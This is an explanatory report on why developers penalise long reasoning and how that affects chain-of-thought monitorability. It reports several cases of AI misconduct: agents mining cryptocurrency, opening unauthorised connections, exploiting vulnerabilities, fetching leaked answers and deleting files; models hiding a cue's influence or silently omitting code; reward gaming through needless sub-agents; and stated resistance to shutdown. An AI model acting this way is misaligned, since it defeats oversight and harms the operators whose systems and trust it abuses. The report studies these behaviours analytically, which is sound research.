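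On a test of predicting diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but readers could no longer infer much about its answer from that. Faithfulness on the test fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Such erratic answers make the model worse, regardless of what its tokens cost.

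The second measure, monitorability, is how well a monitor can detect from the reasoning alone whether something planted in the prompt changed the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues took the method from a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. The score combines how often the monitor catches a real influence with how often it correctly finds none.

Monitorability held up much better than faithfulness. One test gave the model information about the user's opinions and checked whether it adjusted its answers to please the user (sycophancy). No trained model scored more than 0.08 below the model it was trained from, although some had shortened their reasoning by up to 70%. Acknowledging a user's opinion takes only a sentence, and even the shortest chains of thought usually began by summarising the user's profile.

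On medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular diagnosis, scores usually fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 with a target of 512 tokens, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The size of the drop depended on the proportion by which training had shortened a model's reasoning, not on how many tokens remained.

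The heavily shortened models obscured the cue's influence in different ways. Among responses that gave the suggested answer, the share that appeared to ignore the cue rose from 6% to 40% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the share that mentioned the cue as agreeing with the model's own clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. A search for the word "colleagues" would have counted these Qwen3-4B responses as acknowledging the cue's influence.

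These results seem to conflict with the hint experiment, where the most heavily shortened models were the most open. The amount of shortening cannot fully explain the difference, because the hint experiment cut Qwen3-4B's output to as little as 15% of its original length. The reward may explain part of it, since the hint experiment applied its length penalty only to correct answers, while L1 also penalizes wrong ones. Medical questions may also lead models to give plausible justifications more often than general knowledge questions do.

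Earlier experiments also had mixed results. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found that penalizing the number of words had no consistent effect on monitoring, but some of their models learned to exploit flaws in the reward while reasoning in Chinese. The models may have used Chinese because software that separates words by spaces would count very few words in it. Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor and confirmed this in simple artificial tasks.

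The experiments give developers reason to avoid extreme compression, but no reason to expect every length penalty to make monitoring ineffective. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on short, self-contained questions. Qwen3-4B left out code without saying so, which suggests that longer practical tasks may offer more opportunities for shortcuts that don't appear in the reasoning.

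### Stated self-preservation at different budgets

Reasoning length can also affect how a model answers questions about its own future. Gema and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about being switched off or replaced. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of its answers that accepted this outcome fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed between 71% and 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

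Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having a sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people and helping them, while questioning whether the preference was real or simulated. The model may already have had this tendency without showing it in short answers, or encouraging it to reflect at length may have produced it.

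Only Sonnet 4 showed a consistent decline on these questions, and most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. The test records what a model says about a hypothetical shutdown, which may differ from what it would do. Even so, a developer who tested Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have underestimated how often it objected. Gema and colleagues recommend running safety tests across the full range of reasoning lengths. Since o3 showed the opposite trend, a developer cannot assume that the lowest effort level is the safest.

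## What the designs were meant to curb, and the motives behind them

Length penalties have unintended effects. For example, Qwen3-4B learned to leave working code out of a revised program. The effects of a penalty are therefore a poor guide to why a developer added it. Developers' stated purposes are better evidence. Design details that only some purposes would explain also help, though they are less reliable.

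### Stated purposes

The table sorts the designs' targets this way. An entry in the last column marks a result the developer reported or a purpose that is inferred, not an aim the developer announced.

| Target | Stated as a purpose | Reported as an effect, or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in length during training | Moonshot, for Kimi k1.5 | Beam's response lengths stayed broadly stable within each phase of its training data |
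| Redundant checking | Moonshot, for literal repetition in k1.5 | Toggle made repeated verification less common |
| Users' waiting time | DeepSeek, for V3.2; OpenAI and Google, for their settings | – |
| Serving costs and customers' bills | Moonshot, for k1.5, K2 and K2.5; DeepSeek, for V3.2 and V4.1-Flash; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for their settings | Probably also Beam, whose developers wanted to balance performance against token use |
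| Loss of the ability to use extra tokens | Moonshot, for Toggle | Beam's accuracy kept improving up to larger budgets |

Developers most often cite cost as the reason for these designs. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* introduces its effort levels by calling the number of output tokens a key determinant of serving cost, alongside architecture and hardware. A few months earlier, *DeepSeek-V4* gave a different reason for using separate length penalties for each mode. It notes that performance on reasoning tasks depends on computational effort and, without mentioning cost in that passage, presents the penalties as a way to train models for different reasoning capacities.

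Moonshot wanted k1.5 to write less without discouraging trial and error. Many reinforcement learning systems include a value network, a second model that estimates after each step how likely the attempt is to succeed. Moonshot left it out, partly for efficiency and partly because it would penalize a wrong step even if the model later noticed the mistake and recovered. Moonshot considered such detours extremely valuable for learning to reason at length. Its length reward could still shorten them as a side effect, since it counts tokens regardless of their content.

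### The argument from serving cost

The simplest explanation for all these designs is that long answers are expensive to serve. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every output token costs the provider money.
2. Training with a length penalty or a budget makes the model write fewer tokens for users.
3. The provider gains from the reduction.
4. No feature of the designs needs another motive to explain it.

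The first two are hard to dispute. Toggle, for example, did shorten Kimi K2 Thinking's output. But shorter reasoning does little to reduce the computation needed to read a long document. DeepSeek observes that agents have made workloads increasingly heavy in input, such as documents and the results of tool calls, and it designed V4.1-Flash to activate 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

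The third premise is doubtful for a provider that bills by the token. If training makes answers 30% shorter and the price and cost per token stay the same, revenue and profit from output both fall by 30%. The provider would need about 43% more requests to earn as much as before.

Cheaper answers may well attract customers. The complaints about Fable 5 that Forlini reported suggest that providers had to compete on token use. A provider with more requests than its processors can handle also gains immediately, since shorter answers free capacity for other customers. Where users pay a flat subscription, every token saved lowers the provider's costs without lowering its revenue. Moonshot and DeepSeek are in a different position because other companies can download their models and bear the cost of running them, but those companies are still more likely to adopt a model that is cheap to run.

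Cost may not explain every feature of the designs. Kimi k1.5's length reward seems badly suited to saving money, because it does not depend on the absolute number of tokens. Suppose the answers to one problem range from 200 to 1,000 tokens and the answers to another from 2,000 to 10,000. The longest answer to each receives the same penalty, although replacing it with the shortest would save 800 tokens in the first case and 8,000 in the second. A fixed penalty per token would put more pressure on the second problem, where shorter answers would save more money.

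But a relative penalty still reduces the average cost of an answer. If training moves the typical answer from the middle of each range to a quarter of the way up, its length falls from 600 tokens to 400 in the first range and from 6,000 to 4,000 in the second. Both answers become a third shorter, so the choice of a relative penalty is very weak evidence of the motive.

Toggle is harder to explain by serving cost alone. A developer interested only in savings would have no reason to include its standard phases, which do not penalize length. The Kimi Team says the method optimizes for both reasoning ability and computational efficiency. Moonshot plausibly had a commercial reason to protect long reasoning, since customers will pay for it on hard problems, but its motive would then be revenue as well as cost.

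The same reply applies to the max modes. DeepSeek's prompt for V4's Max mode forbids shortcuts, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends testing max effort where capability matters more than token use. It advises developers who use xhigh or max to start with a limit of 64,000 tokens, so that the model has room to think and act. Customers choose these settings and pay for the extra tokens, and they can save money by choosing lower ones. With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and DeepSeek says this makes it more feasible to scale reasoning further.

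A financial motive could explain any design, since a penalty on long answers could save the developer money and a reward for them could sell more tokens. The narrower claim that developers wanted to lower the cost of serving can be tested. It explains well why V3.2 and V4.1-Flash include a penalty, and DeepSeek gives that reason itself. It does not explain Toggle's unrestricted phases, and it covers only one of the three reasons Moonshot gave for k1.5.

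### Rival motives

Moonshot's first reason for k1.5's length penalty was that long reasoning uses a lot of compute in training. This is credible because generating rollouts takes most of the training time, but a length penalty may not reduce the total compute. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early on. If rollouts become 20% shorter but the model needs 30% more of them to reach the same level, training uses 4% more tokens. Moonshot also had a more direct remedy, partial rollouts.

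Saving compute on rollouts seems to have mattered less in V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek ran rollouts at every effort level, including the high ones that use the most compute, and discarded some short rollouts that had already finished. A developer whose main aim was to economize on rollouts would be unlikely to discard finished ones.

Speed is sometimes a separate aim from cost, as Moonshot's work on teams of agents shows. K2.5 can act as the leader of an Agent Swarm, in which it divides a task among sub-agents that work at the same time. Moonshot limited the team's critical steps, meaning the leader's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage:

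critical steps = sum over stages of (leader's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the leader takes one step to assign work to three sub-agents, which then take 10, 8 and 6 steps. The total is 25 steps, but only 11 are critical. If the leader had given each sub-agent 8 steps of work, the total would still be 25, but only 9 would be critical. The limit therefore rewards a division of labour that finishes sooner, whether or not it reduces the total work. On broad information searches, the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and a combined measure of its accuracy and completeness rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

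While training K2.5, Moonshot temporarily rewarded the lead agent for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. This suggests that the company cared about more than the number of tokens it served. However, Toggle was a separate part of the training, so the reward does not show that Toggle was meant to make answers faster.

Human preference, Moonshot's third reason for k1.5's penalty, is less convincing because it is unclear what people were supposed to dislike. A reader of a rambling chain of thought may well prefer a shorter one. Where the provider hides the reasoning, a user can object only to the wait and the bill, which are already separate motives. For K2.5, Moonshot trained reward models to judge qualities such as an appropriate level of detail, but these concern the user's experience of the response, and the report lists them separately from the term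 that controls the token budget.

A developer might also shorten reasoning to get better answers. The clearest example is *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent model called ROME. ROME's developers compared different kinds of fine-tuning data and found that examples with verbose, redundant or self-contradictory reasoning made the model less efficient at tasks and worse at using tools, so they removed those examples. Their stated purpose was to make a better agent, which partly meant a more efficient one.

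Users of Claude Opus 5 noticed similar problems before its release. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), some Anthropic employees saw it reconsider its answers in loops and repeat checks, especially at higher effort. Outside testers reported that it sometimes performed worse at higher effort. Anthropic cautions that its measurements did not confirm all of this feedback.

*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, gives developers a reason to prevent reasoning loops but not to shorten reasoning in general. Across ten models, those that wrote more reasoning tokens tended to pass fewer tests, with a correlation of −0.70, but this could overstate the harm of long reasoning because weak models may simply struggle for longer. When the researchers raised each model's reasoning effort from low to high, five models improved, four did not change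 significantly and one, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got worse. Its score fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because repetitive reasoning loops used up its allowance of 20 steps.

Moonshot's own account rules out answer quality as the main reason for k1.5's penalty, since the company restrained growth that was still raising scores.

The remaining motive is customer control, which explains why V4.1-Flash's penalty varies with effort. DeepSeek wanted a single model that could meet different requirements for waiting time, token budgets and quality. Customer control doesn't explain k1.5's penalty, K2's budgets or Toggle, since none of them gave users a setting. It also depends partly on the other motives, because if reasoning were free and instant, few customers would want less of it, except on tasks where it does harm.

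### Whether the charges were meant to restrain models

A more speculative suggestion is that developers penalized models for using tokens to discourage them from seeking resources. Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any goal, so an agent trained to succeed at its tasks might learn to acquire them even if nobody asked it to. Tokens are a resource too, and on this view a model trained to use fewer of them might also learn to take less of other resources.

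Agents have seized resources during training. While ROME was being trained, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an ordinary security breach. They then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the agent had started the activity by calling tools and running code. In one case it opened a connection from inside the system to an outside computer, which can bypass protection against incoming traffic. It also diverted processors to mining. None of its tasks required either action, and *Let It Flow* calls them "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning.

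A reward meant to prevent such behaviour would most naturally penalise what the agent acquires, such as processors, money, accounts or permissions. Token use is a poor proxy for these. The command that starts a mining program might take 50 tokens, a penalty of 0.005 at a rate of 0.1 per thousand, and the program could then run for days while the model writes nothing. DeepSeek's formula for V4.1-Flash counts only reasoning tokens, so the command itself might incur no penalty. A token penalty could even encourage such behaviour, since an agent can save reasoning tokens by passing work to other programs.

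A safety limit would presumably also hold at maximum effort, where the model works longest and has the most opportunity to do harm. DeepSeek's token penalties are instead smallest at that setting, and Toggle suspends its token budget in every other phase. In V4.1-Flash some penalty remains even at effort 100, because an exponential penalty never reaches zero, but a safety limit that customers can weaken by changing a setting would be badly designed.

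The most direct test of whether a token penalty restrains agents would be to train one model with it and another without it, then compare how often each took resources that its task did not require. The reports from Moonshot, DeepSeek and ROME's developers do not describe such a test, and neither does Anthropic's account of its audit of Opus 5.

ROME is the best place to look for a link between overthinking and unsafe behaviour, since its developers dealt with both. They responded to the mining and the unauthorized connection by building a set of safety scenarios. Some were ordinary tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding task in which changing a protected system file would be a convenient shortcut. They then produced examples of safe behaviour in these scenarios for later training. They removed the overthinking examples because these harmed efficiency and tool use, and did not present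 the removal as a safety measure.

DeepSeek also discusses reward exploitation separately from the length penalty. V4.1-Flash's agents frequently tried to exploit flaws in their rewards during training. Some used recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or obtained leaked answers from servers that distribute software packages, and others deleted essential files. DeepSeek tightened the permissions and network rules of the isolated environments in which the agents worked. If an agent crashed its environment, the attempt counted as a failure and the training software received a special signal. DeepSeek turns to the length penalty immediately afterwards and discusses it in terms of serving cost and the trade-off with quality.

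Moonshot's reports on k1.5 and K2.5 use the word "resources" in connection with length, but in both cases it refers to the company's computing costs, not to this motive. In the k1.5 report, Moonshot's concern is that a single long rollout might monopolize the training system. In the K2.5 report, Moonshot says it added a budget term to optimize resource consumption and improve token efficiency. The reasons Moonshot gives in the two reports for limiting length are efficiency, human preference and the ability to make use of extra tokens.

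K2.5's training produced one behaviour that resembles resource-seeking. Some leaders of an Agent Swarm learned to create many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task, which earned them the reward for working in parallel. Moonshot treated this as an exploited flaw in the reward. It added a reward for subtasks that the sub-agents completed, and gradually reduced both rewards to zero. It did not penalise each extra sub-agent, which would have been an obvious step for a company that wanted to teach its model restraint.

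Anthropic tests Claude for several related tendencies. In the audit of Opus 5, another model led about 3,200 sessions in simulated situations, and a judge scored the results. The measures include self-preservation, probing a sandbox's limits for no task-related reason, and cooperating with a request to copy the model's weights to an unauthorized server. No measure is named for acquiring money or computing power. The investigating model could change Opus 5's effort level, but Anthropic reports each score as an average over all sessions, so the results do not show whether lower effort made such behaviour rarer.

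Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. These findings are not evidence that Anthropic created effort levels to prevent such attempts.

A token penalty might still restrain agents in ways nobody intended. For instance, an agent that writes less has fewer opportunities to plan a departure from its task. The experiments on shortcuts and candour did not measure this effect, and even if it is real, it would not show why developers added the penalty.

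### What silence can show

The absence of a stated motive is evidence against it only if the developer would probably have mentioned it. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% credence that a developer wanted its length penalty to restrain resource-seeking. If a developer with that motive would mention it 80% of the time, and one without it never would, silence lowers the credence to

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 2%

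If a developer with the motive would mention it only 10% of the time, its omission lowers the reader's credence only slightly, to about 9%. The percentages are invented, but they show why the same omission is stronger evidence in some documents than in others.

Moonshot and DeepSeek both explain why they limited length without mentioning safety, which is fairly good evidence that safety was not a motive. Moonshot also published the formulas for k1.5 and Toggle. DeepSeek openly describes its agents' misbehaviour a few paragraphs from the length penalty and could easily have mentioned a connection. Companies also generally like to advertise safety motives. The inference is weaker for V3.2, where DeepSeek disclosed neither the formula nor the size of the penalty.

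Little can be inferred when a company does not disclose its rewards. Anthropic's description of Opus 5's training covers the data sources, the company's web crawler and the aim of matching the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. It does not mention effort levels or any penalty for using tokens. Hallie says that Anthropic does train Claude for effort levels, so the description is incomplete. The earlier system card for Opus 4.5 had a separate section on the effort parameter, which suggests that what a card covers depends partly on editorial choices.

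Companies also have competitive reasons to leave things out. Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to check a draft of Opus 5's alignment assessment for omissions and misleading statements. It told the model that it preferred to be as transparent as possible but did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information. The details of a reward function could easily be sensitive in this way. The undisclosed rewards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might therefore include a penalty on acquired resources, a plain length penalty or no length term.

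This uncertainty does not make the restraint hypothesis more likely. It also applies to developers' stated purposes, which may be true but incomplete. A company has more to lose by admitting it shortened answers to protect its margins than by saying it did so for safety, so an unstated motive is more likely to be commercial than safety-related.
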